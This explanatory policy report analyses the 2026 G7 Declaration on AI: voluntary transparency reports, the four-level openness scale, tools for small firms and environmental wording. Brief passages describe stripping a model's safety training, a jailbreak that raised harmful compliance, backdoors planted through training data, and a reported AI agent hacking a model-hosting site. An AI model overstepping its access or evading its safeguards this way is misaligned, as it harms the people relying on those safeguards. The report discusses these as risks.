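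Most organisations also failed to distinguish what they were doing from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions. If the OECD asks whether a company has a privacy policy, the company can say yes without explaining how it keeps personal data out of a model's answers.

Some caution is needed with this assessment too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft fund Brookings, and one of the authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The authors disclosed both facts. The findings are unflattering to the companies, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but the recommendations are mild and call for better voluntary reports rather than compulsory ones.

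Version 2.0 follows some of that advice. The OECD introduced questions suited to different roles and a mix of structured and open answers, as Bogen and colleagues had asked. They had also wanted more figures and a clear statement of which parts of a report an outsider had audited. The OECD still does not ask for either, although organisations can mention outside testing or auditors in several answers.

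### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the initiative, including many outside the G7. According to CAIDP, the group had 66 member countries and regions by 16 March 2026, when it announced an Action Plan for the year at a meeting in Tokyo. Membership is voluntary, so the plan does not oblige anyone to report. A separate Partners' Community of 38 companies, international bodies and non-profits helps promote the process.

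Some governments support the process even though organisations in their countries are not allowed to report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries in January, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya was another, although France invited it to the ministers' meeting in Paris. The OECD accepts reports only from organisations in its member countries and in countries that have joined certain related AI initiatives. Widening that rule would be a simple way to bring in more organisations, since the OECD does not have to assess their reports.

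### Is voluntary reporting worth having?

Critics argue that an unaudited report rewards companies for presenting themselves well. The change to tick-boxes could make this worse. If one developer pays two consultants to test a model for a day and another gives 100 outside experts access for several months, both can tick "independent third-party red teaming", which means outsiders trying to make a system fail. Version 1 required developers to describe the testing in words, which might have made the difference obvious.

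In version 2.0, a model developer can tick a box to show that it publishes information about where its training data came from, and add a link. The tick does not show how good that information is. OpenAI could truthfully tick the box, because it publishes such information for some models, in broad categories such as public sources, partners and users. But Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an independent scoring project, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

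CAIDP is a member of the Partners' Community and welcomed the first reports, but it wants binding law. In a 2025 statement to the G7, it wrote that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". Companies also decide for themselves whether to take part, so a developer with poor safety practices can avoid an embarrassing report by not writing one. The absence of Meta and xAI doesn't prove anything about their practices, but the framework gives nobody the power to require them to report.

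Supporters reply that the reports create a common format where none existed. Once hundreds of organisations answer the same questions, a researcher can count how many use outside testers and see whether the number rises. A hospital choosing between two suppliers can compare their answers. Bogen and colleagues also found that reporting can help a company notice gaps in its policies and settle who is responsible for what, a benefit that does not depend on anyone else reading the report.

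When University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, some objected to ranking or scoring the reports. Their objection is understandable, since a low score would penalise a company that had volunteered to report, while competitors that had not would receive no score. But if no one assesses quality, a company with excellent practices gains little over one that only writes a good report.

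Binding rules in the EU and California already cover the most powerful models:

| | Hiroshima reports | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of the most powerful models, with most duties limited to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
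| What they disclose | Answers to the questionnaire | A public summary of training data; risk documentation mostly for the regulator | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report them | Report to the European Commission | Report to the state, normally within 15 days |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | European Commission | State attorney general |
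| Maximum penalty | Removal from the HAIP Brand list | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The Hiroshima reports therefore add little to what the law requires of the largest developers. California also bans these developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The only specific penalty for giving the OECD a false answer is removal from the list, though general laws against misleading customers or investors might apply.

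The case for the voluntary reports is stronger for organisations that these rules on powerful models do not cover, such as a transport operator that uses AI or a start-up that builds on someone else's model. Few of them would otherwise publish anything about how they manage AI risks. A government that later wanted to make such reports compulsory could start from the OECD's questions and add an audit, which would be easier than designing a new system.

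## What counts as open AI on the G7's four-level scale?

A model is on the scale if anyone can download its weights free of charge, along with the code needed to run it. Its level depends on its licence and on how much of the training material the developer has released. Most well-known downloadable models are at the two lower levels, because their developers withhold the training data and at least some of the training code.

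### The parts of a model and the four levels

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Deployment code loads them and turns a question into an answer. With these two parts, a company can run the model on its own computers and adapt it by further training on new examples. To rebuild it from scratch, the company would also need the training data and the training code, including the training settings and the programs that filtered the data.

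Data information is a description that can stand in for data the developer cannot share. It covers what the data contain, where they came from and how the developer selected and filtered them. It also lists where others can find the public parts or buy the parts that are for sale. The G7 ministers combine these parts with the licence to define four levels:

| Level | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
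|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All that can be shared, with data information for the rest | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for instance by country or purpose |

A buyer can place a model by asking up to five questions:

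1. Can anyone download the weights and deployment code free of charge? If not, the model is not on the scale.
2. Does the licence allow anyone to use, change and pass on the model for any purpose? If not, it is Weights Available AI.
3. Has the developer released all the training code under an open-source licence? If not, it is Open Weights AI.
4. Has the developer released all the training data as well? If so, it is Open Source AI with Open Data.
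5. Is it legally or technically impossible to share the missing data, and has the developer published data information instead? If both are true, it is Open Source AI. Otherwise it is Open Weights AI.

### Where do real models fall?

| Model | Licence for the weights | Training code | Training data | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Ai2, a US non-profit) | Apache 2.0, open source | Released | Released | Open Source AI with Open Data |
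| Pythia (EleutherAI, a US non-profit) | Apache 2.0 | Released | Documented, but includes pirated books | Open Source AI, on a strict reading |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | MIT, open source | Partly released | Withheld | Open Weights AI |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own, with restrictions | Withheld | Withheld | Weights Available AI |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Weights not released | Withheld | Withheld | Not on the scale |

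Pythia is the hardest to place on the scale. EleutherAI set out to release everything, but the training data included nearly 200,000 books copied without permission, and the site hosting them removed them in 2023 after rights holders complained. EleutherAI could not license those books to anyone, so the exception for legal impossibility seems to apply.

Llama 4 has all three kinds of restriction the ministers give as examples. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use it, a separate policy bans certain uses, and Meta does not license the models that handle images to companies based in the EU.

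Industry analysts at RedMonk applied the scale to a larger sample soon after the ministers published it. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* classifies 28 of 68 models as closed, 20 as Open Weights and 20 as Weights Available. None reached the upper two levels, though DeepSeek came closest because it had released some of its training code. RedMonk excluded OLMo and Pythia because they could not compete with the leading models.

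### Where the scale is hard to apply

Suppose a company releases its weights and all its code under an open-source licence, but withholds a collection of maths solutions because it paid experts $10 million to write them. The company could share the solutions, even though doing so would be expensive, so its model counts only as Open Weights AI. A competitor that released its weights but no training code would get the same label.

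If the company had bought the solutions from a publisher under a contract that forbids passing them on, it could say that sharing is legally impossible and claim the higher label. The ministers do not say whether a restriction counts if the developer agreed to it, so a company could choose contracts that let it claim the higher label.

What is legally impossible also varies by country. A developer might be confident that it can share a text in the United States but not in Germany, because the two countries have different rules on when copyright ends. The ministers don't define technical impossibility either. It might cover web pages that have since disappeared, but it is less clear whether it covers datasets that are too large to host. As in the principles for minors, there is an editing error in the definition of data information, which "must should include" a full description of the data.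 A developer with an incomplete description would fail to meet the definition only if "must" is the intended word.

A restrictive licence can also put a model at the bottom of the scale, whatever else is released with it. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, came with its code and detailed documentation of its data. But its licence bans certain harmful uses, so BLOOM belongs with Llama 4 at the bottom. For a researcher who wants to understand how a model was made, BLOOM is far more open than DeepSeek-R1, which ranks above it.

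Some releases fall under more than one level. DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1 that it had built on other companies' models, and those based on Llama remain subject to Meta's terms. Other licences are almost open. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with the added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. It is unclear from the ministers' wording whether this condition counts as a restriction on use.

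### What did the Open Source Initiative contribute?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped draft the openness document and joined the negotiations online and in Paris. G7 France's *Le G7 s'engage pour un numérique responsable* (2026) confirms that France negotiated the text with the OSI and the OECD. O'Brien, the OSI's director, called the document the first of its kind written with so much direct contact between governments and the open-source community.

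The OSI also had an interest in the outcome. The ministers direct readers to its website, among others, to find out which licences count as open source. But they did not simply adopt the OSI's Open Source AI Definition of October 2024, and wrote that the meaning of the term "remains contested".

Under that definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code and data information. The definition differs from the G7's Open Source AI level mainly in how it treats the data themselves. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes, and the last row of the table adds the case of commercial secrets.

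| Training data | OSI definition and guidance | G7's Open Source AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open data that anyone may copy and pass on | Share them | Share them |
| Public web pages that anyone can read | Say where to find them | Share them, or describe them if sharing is impossible |
| Data available from someone else, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get them | Share them, or describe them if sharing is impossible |
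| Private data, such as patients' records | Describe them in detail | Describe them if sharing is impossible |
| Data the developer could share but prefers to keep secret | Unclear | Share them |

The last row is unclear because the definition requires only a description of the data, while the OSI's guidance lists "all legally shareable data" among the things people need to modify a system. The G7 ministers resolved this by requiring the data to be published unless that is impossible.

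The G7 version is looser in another respect. The Open Source Initiative requires enough information for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". The ministers copied much of the surrounding text but left out that requirement. They ask for "sufficiently detailed" information without saying what it should be sufficient for.

### Critics of the OSI's definition

*The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that at least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, supported the definition when it came out. But some critics thought it asked for too little, and others thought it asked for too much.

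Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, thought the Open Source AI Definition required too little, as he argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (Kühn, 2024). The Free Software Foundation, which has campaigned for users' control over software since the 1980s, takes a similar view. In slides for a talk at FOSDEM, a yearly developers' conference in Brussels, it argued that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In April 2026, Slashdot reported that the foundation had also called licences that ban harmful uses, like BLOOM's, "nonfree and unethical".

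The definition requires more than companies provide when they publish their models but not the data. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* expected it to cause problems for Meta, which had been calling Llama open source. Llama 2 and models from Microsoft and Mistral had already failed when the OSI's volunteers tested the definition on them.

The OSI defends its middle position partly on practical grounds. It argues that requiring every model to come with all its data would limit open-source AI to areas where all the data are open, which would exclude most medical AI. In *Training data access*, a contributor to the OSI's online forum doubted that anyone could train a competitive language model entirely on freely licensed material.

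The OSI also argues that training data are not the equivalent of a program's source code. Its volunteers concluded that people who want to modify a model need the training code more than the data. That depends on the modification. A developer needs the weights and some Welsh text to improve a model's Welsh, but would probably need the original data to find out why the model gives wrong drug doses for children or to remove pirated books from it.

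Others objected to having a single threshold for open source AI. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that the OSI should have helped to define a spectrum. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness in AI* (2024) was more favorable, crediting the definition mainly with making clear what is not open source.

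The G7 ministers chose a spectrum and gave both camps a label. RedMonk argues that this preserves the term "open source AI" but makes it irrelevant, because no leading model meets the requirements and "open weights" will become the usual term. RedMonk welcomes that change because companies could then advertise openness without weakening the meaning of "open source". However, a company content with the Open Weights label has little reason to release its training code.

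### Open washing and what a buyer would learn

In the Declaration, the G7 ministers name open washing, which means advertising a product as more open than it is, as a practice to avoid. They ask anyone who calls an AI "open" to state which parts are available and with what restrictions. They add that ambiguity "can undermine trust and weaken AI adoption".

The best-known accusation of open washing concerns Meta's Llama 2. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the model was never open source and that the complaints against Meta reached the mainstream press. OpenUK, a British industry body, had supported the 2023 launch as "open innovation", so it is a sympathetic source.

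Suppose an Italian company wants to build a tool for reading X-rays. If Meta advertised Llama 4 as "Weights Available", the company would know to check the licence, which does not allow it to use the image models. If a model were labelled "Open Weights", the company would know that it could adapt the model, sell the result and keep using it even if the developer went bankrupt. With Open Source AI, it could also study how the model was trained. With open data, it could check whether the X-rays used to test the model had been in the training set, which would inflate the test results.

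None of the labels indicates whether a model is accurate or safe, and no one checks that developers use them correctly. The ministers gave no organisation that job, and the OSI says it will not review individual AI systems.

As of early December 2026, no government, company or model-sharing site appears to have adopted the labels. In June, Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness* (2026) recorded no further step after ministers adopted the document in Paris. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers share their models, already display the licence, which answers the second of the five questions. To use the G7 labels, these sites would also have to ask developers about training code and data.

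EU law already makes a similar distinction. The AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the model is among the most powerful. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users from this exemption, so the legal line is close to the one between Open Weights and Weights Available. For a company that wants the exemption, it is a stronger reason to change its licence than the G7 text.

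### How good is the evidence for the benefits?

The ministers rely on *Benefits of AI openness*, a discussion paper that France had asked the OECD to write. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper's main findings are that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price, and that across 33 countries, more open-source AI activity goes with higher economic growth.

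The growth finding is the weaker of the two. The OECD measured activity by contributions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A country with many skilled programmers and well-funded technology firms would probably have both more contributions and faster growth, even if openness had no effect. GitHub contributions also measure work on software, not the use of open models. The result is compatible with a benefit, but a minister could not use it to predict how much supporting open models would add to GDP.

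The 90% figure may come from a study by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance and usually caught up within 13 weeks. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that they combined usage data from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, with scores from two sites that compare models. Open models cost 23 cents per million tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), against $1.86 for closed models, but closed models still made up about 80% of usage.

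Nagle and Yue calculated that better choices of model would cut users' costs by more than 70%, or roughly $25 billion a year in a world market of about $35 billion. The calculation leaves out the cost of switching. It relies on data from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1% of global spending and whose customers are unusually willing to change models. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

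A gap of 10% can matter much more on a long task than on a single question. Suppose a closed model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and an open one 85.5%, which is 90% as good. If the task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result, the closed model succeeds 60% of the time and the open one 21%. Some customers who pay eight times as much for closed models may therefore be making a sensible choice.

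The gap between open and closed models has probably narrowed since. Mozilla, which also favours open source, put it at 3% in 2026. It also estimated that open models had a third of usage but only 4% of revenue. In July, OpenUK wrote that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, appeared to match the best closed models.

According to a summary of the OECD's paper by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, closed models are cheaper for light use because the customer needs no hardware or specialists, while open models become cheaper for an organisation that processes large volumes on its own or rented machines. A ministry that handles millions of letters a year could save a great deal with an open model, but a ten-person firm might save nothing.

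### Dual use, vulnerabilities and recall

The OECD's discussion paper leaves out the risks of openness, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweigh them. The ministers write that openness should be assessed in light of dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks, but they leave the details to future work. The OECD's earlier guide for policymakers, *AI Openness* (2025), covers both the benefits and the risks.

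**Dual use** means that the same ability can be used for good or harm. A model that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison. A company that runs a closed model can refuse requests and block accounts. Once people have the weights, they can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and they can train it to stop refusing requests. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

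Defenders of open models answer that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. This is a fair test, and for most models the added danger is probably small. But the test gets harder to pass as models improve, and a developer has to apply it before release because the model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

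Outside researchers can examine an open model closely and report its vulnerabilities, but attackers can also look for them and practise exploiting them on a private copy. If the developer publishes a corrected version, every user has to install it, and some never will.

**Supply-chain risks** come from relying on parts that someone else made. An attacker could plant text in the training data that makes a model write insecure code when given a certain phrase, and a company that downloads the weights would be unlikely to notice. The sites that host the models are also targets. OpenUK reports that OpenAI admitted one of its AI agents had hacked one of them, Hugging Face.

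Open training data would help with this last group of risks, because outsiders could search the data for planted text. That may explain why the ministers oddly attribute malicious use, vulnerabilities and weak accountability to AI "that is not fully open". The attribution makes sense for accountability but not for malicious use, since a criminal can misuse a fully open model at least as easily as one whose training data are secret.

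Developers also cannot recall weights after releasing them. Meta restricted its first Llama model to researchers in early 2023, but it leaked within a week, and anyone who downloaded it then can still run it. Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 because it had never released their weights. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that when OpenAI released open weights in August 2025, some people praised the transparency and others feared faster misuse.

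### The American debate over Chinese open models

The same permanence makes open models attractive to governments that worry about being cut off. OpenUK argues that the American order restricting Anthropic's models, together with export controls on chips, pushed users outside the United States towards Chinese open models, which Washington cannot withdraw.

The United States had wanted the world to build on American open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them, partly because widely used models can become global standards. A year later, China led in open models, and its Kimi K3 model caused what OpenUK calls "turmoil" in Washington. Rumours spread of an executive order against open models in general, or only Chinese ones. By 23 July, the rumours had shifted to informal pressure on American companies to stop using Chinese models.

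Those who want restrictions can point to tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 the centre reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek has since replaced that model, and the centre is part of a government that sees China as a rival, but the gap was large. The United States and China also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. American officials object to Chinese companies doing this with American models.

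A company that runs a Chinese model's weights on its own servers can use the model without sending private data to China. This addresses the most common fear about Chinese models, and Nagle makes the same point about open models generally. The weights could still contain a hidden flaw, but a company can limit the damage by restricting what the model can access. A ban would leave the affected companies to pay for closed models or use weaker open ones. Nagle proposes that the United States invest in better open models, since poorer countries will otherwise depend on China's.

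The G7 scale does not consider a model's country of origin or whether a government thinks it is dangerous. A Chinese model under the MIT licence ranks above Llama 4, and a government that thinks the Chinese model is dangerous cannot use the scale to say so. A government also could not pay for an American or European open-source model and keep China from using it, because an open-source licence has to allow everyone to use the model. A licence that excluded Chinese companies would move the model down to Weights Available.

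## What does the Declaration offer small businesses that want to use AI?

Small businesses get a free online questionnaire that takes about five minutes and ends with a list of government support programmes. The ministers promised to put the questionnaire on a new G7 website about AI training. That website does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. The ministers announced no new money, computing power or data for small firms.

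### How far behind are small firms?

In OECD countries, 52.0% of large firms (at least 250 employees) used AI in 2025, compared with 17.4% of small firms (10 to 49 employees), according to the OECD (2026). The figures exclude micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, although the ministers' term "MSMEs" includes them.

*SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from ICSB, an international association for small-business research, puts the share of small firms using AI at 7% in 2023 and 17.5% in 2025, while the share of large firms rose from 30.4% to 52.1%. The gap grew by about 11 percentage points but narrowed in relative terms. Large firms were more than four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023, and about three times as likely in 2025.

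Figures for individual G7 countries are harder to compare. In Italy, 16.4% of firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 20% across the EU, according to the 2025 Eurostat figures in Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In the United States, between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

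Other surveys give much higher numbers. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro-area study in which Italy had one of the lowest adoption rates, at just under 65%. Only 7% of firms in that study called their use significant, so the study probably counted a lot of casual experimenting. According to Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report*, the OECD surveyed just over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries and found that 61% used at least one application with AI in it. The OECD found these firms through online platforms, so they were more digital than most.

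In 2024, researchers at the US Census Bureau found that the most common reason American businesses gave for not using AI was that they had no use for it. That may be true of some, but a roofer who writes 20 quotes a month may not know that software could draft them.

Firms that do see a use for AI face other obstacles. In the OECD survey, the barriers to digital tools in general that they named most often were maintenance costs (39%) and hardware costs (37%), and many lacked time for training, according to EntNerd's *OECD Study*. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 800 firms in G7 countries, which found that small firms also lacked good data and struggled to find suppliers with products suited to their needs. All 800 already used AI, so their answers may not apply to firms that have never tried it.

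### What is the Readiness Tool?

The OECD built the G7 SME AI Readiness Tool under the French presidency, and anyone can now use it online. But in late October the site, the OECD's *Is your business AI-ready?* (2026), was still labelled a "pilot version". It covered only G7 countries and was available only in English, which is a barrier for business owners in Italy or Japan who don't read the language. Governments had given the content only a preliminary check, so the OECD warns that it may contain mistakes.

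An owner or manager answers about 18 questions in six sections. The answers stay in the user's browser, and the OECD does not collect them. The table shows what a fictional 20-employee furniture maker near Lyon might report.

| Section | What it covers | The furniture maker's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Firm profile | Country, sector and other basic facts | French manufacturer with 20 employees |
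| Foundations | Digital tools, technical staff, investment, data and cybersecurity | Online shop; no IT specialist; old orders in spreadsheets |
| AI complexity | The kind of AI in use and the stage of adoption | Office staff use ChatGPT without modifying it |
| AI scope | How many parts of the business use AI | Quotes and marketing only |
| AI readiness | Staff skills and the management of risks | No training, and no rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot |
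| Barriers and support needs | Obstacles, and up to three kinds of help wanted | Cost and skills; wants training and advice |

The OECD then compares the firm with its taxonomy of AI adopters. Complexity ranges from AI built into ordinary software, such as a spam filter, to advanced systems that run important parts of a business. Scope ranges from one person's experiment to use across the whole company. Together they give four profiles:

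| | Used in one or a few parts of the business | Used in most or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or off-the-shelf AI | Novice | Optimiser |
| Customised or advanced AI | Explorer | Champion |

The furniture maker is a Novice. It would become an Optimiser if it also used ready-made AI for purchasing, production planning and customer service, and began to coordinate these uses. It would instead become an Explorer if its only new step were to train a model on its old orders to predict how much timber a job would waste.

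The taxonomy's third dimension is digital maturity, or how well a firm's technology, skills and management can support its use of AI. The furniture maker would probably do badly on this, since a model can't learn much from incomplete spreadsheets. The results page also has a scorecard, but the OECD doesn't explain in its FAQ how it calculates the scores, so an owner who disagrees with a result would find it hard to tell what caused it.

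The list of support programmes at the end is probably more useful to the firm than its profile, because it includes programmes that many owners of 20-person firms will not have heard of. France's "Osez l'IA" plan offers training and subsidised assessments of how a business could use AI, and a separate €24 million fund guarantees loans for AI, according to the G7's *SME AI Adoption Roadmap* (2025).

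The tool does less than France described. The French government said in its press kit that the tool would help firms assess both their ability to use AI and what they would gain from it. The OECD offers a profile, a scorecard, examples and a list of programmes, but no estimate of the gain. The furniture maker would be rated a Novice but would still not know whether the timber model would pay for itself.

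The profiles are also uninformative for most users, because 76% of the AI-using firms in the OECD's survey were Novices. The OECD deliberately left businesses that don't use AI out of the taxonomy. It still invites them to take the questionnaire, and the list of programmes could help them.

### Where is the Training Hub?

The Declaration says the tool will be available on the G7 AI Training Hub, which it describes as "created by" the group of officials who handle employment policy. But when the labour ministers met in Geneva 11 days later, they wrote that they "will establish" the hub (G7, 2026). The OECD is to host the hub. For now, the tool has its own website.

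The labour ministers described an overview of public and private AI training programmes in G7 countries, although the name suggests courses. The furniture maker could use it to compare courses, but would still have to pay for one or find a free one, and give staff time to attend.

### What did France build on?

Italy commissioned a report on AI in smaller firms for its 2024 G7 presidency. The report focused on manufacturing and identified computing power, digital skills, money to invest and management skills as the main factors in adoption. In 2025, Canada extended the work to all sectors and helped fund the OECD paper that introduced the four profiles.

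The ministers who met in Montréal that December also adopted the G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which is written for governments. According to the blueprint, firms need structured plans that connect AI tools with particular business tasks, and should involve their workers in drawing up those plans. Otherwise AI may remain a "peripheral tool", as it is at the furniture maker, which uses AI to write about its furniture but not in production.

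France turned a classification meant for officials into something a business owner can use. This is an improvement, because few owners would read a long OECD paper to find out which category they belong to. The money for AI adoption still comes from national governments.

### Does AI raise productivity by 15 to 40%?

In the press kit, the French government cites "experimental studies" showing productivity gains of about 25% to 40% on cognitive tasks and about 15% for a business unit. It doesn't name the studies, but the figures closely match those from three well-known 2023 studies.

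The first figure probably comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited AI, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% better. If this is France's source, the press kit presents a quality score as a productivity gain. The 40% could also come from a study by Noy and Zhang, in which 453 professionals did short writing tasks and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time.

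The consultants' experiment also included a task that the researchers chose because AI would handle it badly. Consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. That matters for a small firm, which may have nobody with the expertise to notice a bad answer.

The 15% matches the result of a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. A software company introduced an AI assistant in stages to more than 5,000 support agents, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained most. This is good evidence about one large support operation, but a 20-person furniture maker doesn't have what that company had: thousands of people doing similar work, and records of past conversations to train the AI on.

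A gain on some tasks is also much smaller as a share of a whole firm's work. Suppose four of the furniture maker's 20 employees spend half their time writing, and AI reduces that time by 25%. The firm saves half of one full-time job, or 2.5% of its total working time, before subtracting the time needed to check the results. The models in these studies were much weaker than today's, so the saving per task may now be larger, but it still wouldn't apply to the 16 employees who cut and assemble wood.

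Comparisons between firms show larger differences. The OECD reports that AI users are usually over 4% more productive than firms of similar size in the same sector, and sometimes over 15%. But well-run firms with good software and skilled staff are more likely to adopt AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to AI. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 OECD countries, finds that differences in skills and technology explain part of the advantage.

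Aldasoro and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI itself in a 2026 study of more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity in EU firms by 4%, with the benefits concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. Their method rests on the debatable assumption that AI adoption by similar American firms affects European firms' productivity only by making the European firms more likely to adopt AI. Even so, 4% is a more realistic guide for a whole company than 25%.

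In a randomised experiment with 640 entrepreneurs running very small businesses in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some of them an AI business adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the same is true in G7 countries, encouraging every small firm to adopt AI could hurt some of those that most need help.

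The gains may also take time. American manufacturers that adopted AI tended to become less productive before they improved, according to research that the OECD cites. A large company can absorb a bad year more easily than a small one, so advice and loans may matter most after a firm has bought its first AI system.

### What did the technology industry want?

The day before the ministers met, TECH7, a group of technology industry associations from the G7 countries and the EU, published its own requests. It named four barriers to AI adoption: a shortage of skills, limited access to good data, inconsistent regulation, and too little computing power for small and medium-sized firms (TECH7, 2026).

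| TECH7's request | What the Declaration offers |
|---|---|
| Practical tools for assessing skills gaps | The Readiness Tool |
| Shared training platforms | The planned hub, as a guide to existing programmes |
| Vouchers and other financial incentives | Nothing new |
| Shared access to computing power | Nothing new for small firms in the G7 |
| Public purchasing that creates demand for AI | General support for procurement guidelines |
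| Funded plans with deadlines | None |

The associations published these requests too late to change a text that officials had largely negotiated, and the ministers mostly accepted those that would cost little. TECH7's members also represent companies that sell AI and cloud services, so some of the voucher money would go to those companies. Vouchers could still be worthwhile, but a government would want to check that firms used them for something they needed and would not have bought anyway.

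### Can a questionnaire make a difference?

A firm can complete the questionnaire and still lack money, skilled staff and usable data. The ICSB wrote that small firms that had adopted AI and fallen further behind had been "given a tool and not the conditions to use it". It was referring to AI in general, but the criticism also fits the questionnaire. Open models may not solve the cost problem either, since they mainly save money for heavy users.

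France replies that a lack of information is itself a major obstacle. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) lends this some support, as it suggests making public support programmes more visible and easier to use. A five-minute questionnaire that leads an owner to a subsidised adviser is worth having, but its value depends on the programmes available, so it will do little for a firm in a country that offers few good ones.

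It will also be hard to find out whether the tool works. The OECD does not collect users' answers, which protects firms that might not want to reveal their weak cybersecurity. But it also means the OECD cannot follow a group of Novices to see whether they applied for support or became more productive. Governments could still learn something by asking businesses that apply for support whether the tool led them to apply.

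## Why does the Declaration say so little about AI's environmental impact?

The United States would not accept an environmental priority, and the text needed every member's approval, so the ministers wrote about energy supply and the efficient use of resources instead. They recognise that AI will put pressure on electricity grids, but they set no target for using less energy and do not ask companies to publish what their models consume.

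### How the title changed

France first called this priority the "environmental impact of digital technology". According to The Star, the French finance ministry said that even the title was a "red line" for the American side. By 27 May, two days before the ministers met, the title was "the resilience and sustainability of the digital sector". French officials told reporters that day that the United States would not commit to tackling the sector's environmental impact or discuss regulating companies, Herrero reported. The adopted text replaced "sustainability" with "resource efficiency". The French government did not fully update its press kit, where the same session is about *performance* in the table of contents and *durabilité* (sustainability) in the agenda.

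These accounts of the American position all come from French officials, but they fit the American and British refusal to sign the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency (IEA). Britain said the statement was not clear enough on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States gave no detailed reason, so its refusal doesn't prove that it objected to the word "sustainable". By October 2025 it had accepted a G7 text that mentions the IEA's observatory by name.

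### What the ministers wrote instead

The G7 declaration does not contain the words "emissions", "climate", "carbon", "water" or "data centre". "Environment" occurs only in phrases such as "digital environments", and "sustainable" only in the name of a development project in Africa. Agence Europe reported that the ministers recognised data centres' growing consumption of energy and natural resources, but the ministers attributed that consumption to "digital technologies" in general.

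The G7's energy ministers, including the American one, agreed in October 2025 on the Energy and AI Work Plan, which refers to the observatory. The plan shows how much the United States had already accepted before France took over the presidency.

| Subject | What France wanted in 2026 | Work Plan, October 2025 | Declaration, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | More efficient infrastructure and models | Reliable supply, and efficiency | Reliable supply, and efficiency |
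| Data centres | Covered as digital infrastructure | Named throughout | Not named |
| Emissions | Treated as a growing problem | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Water | Measured and used more efficiently | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
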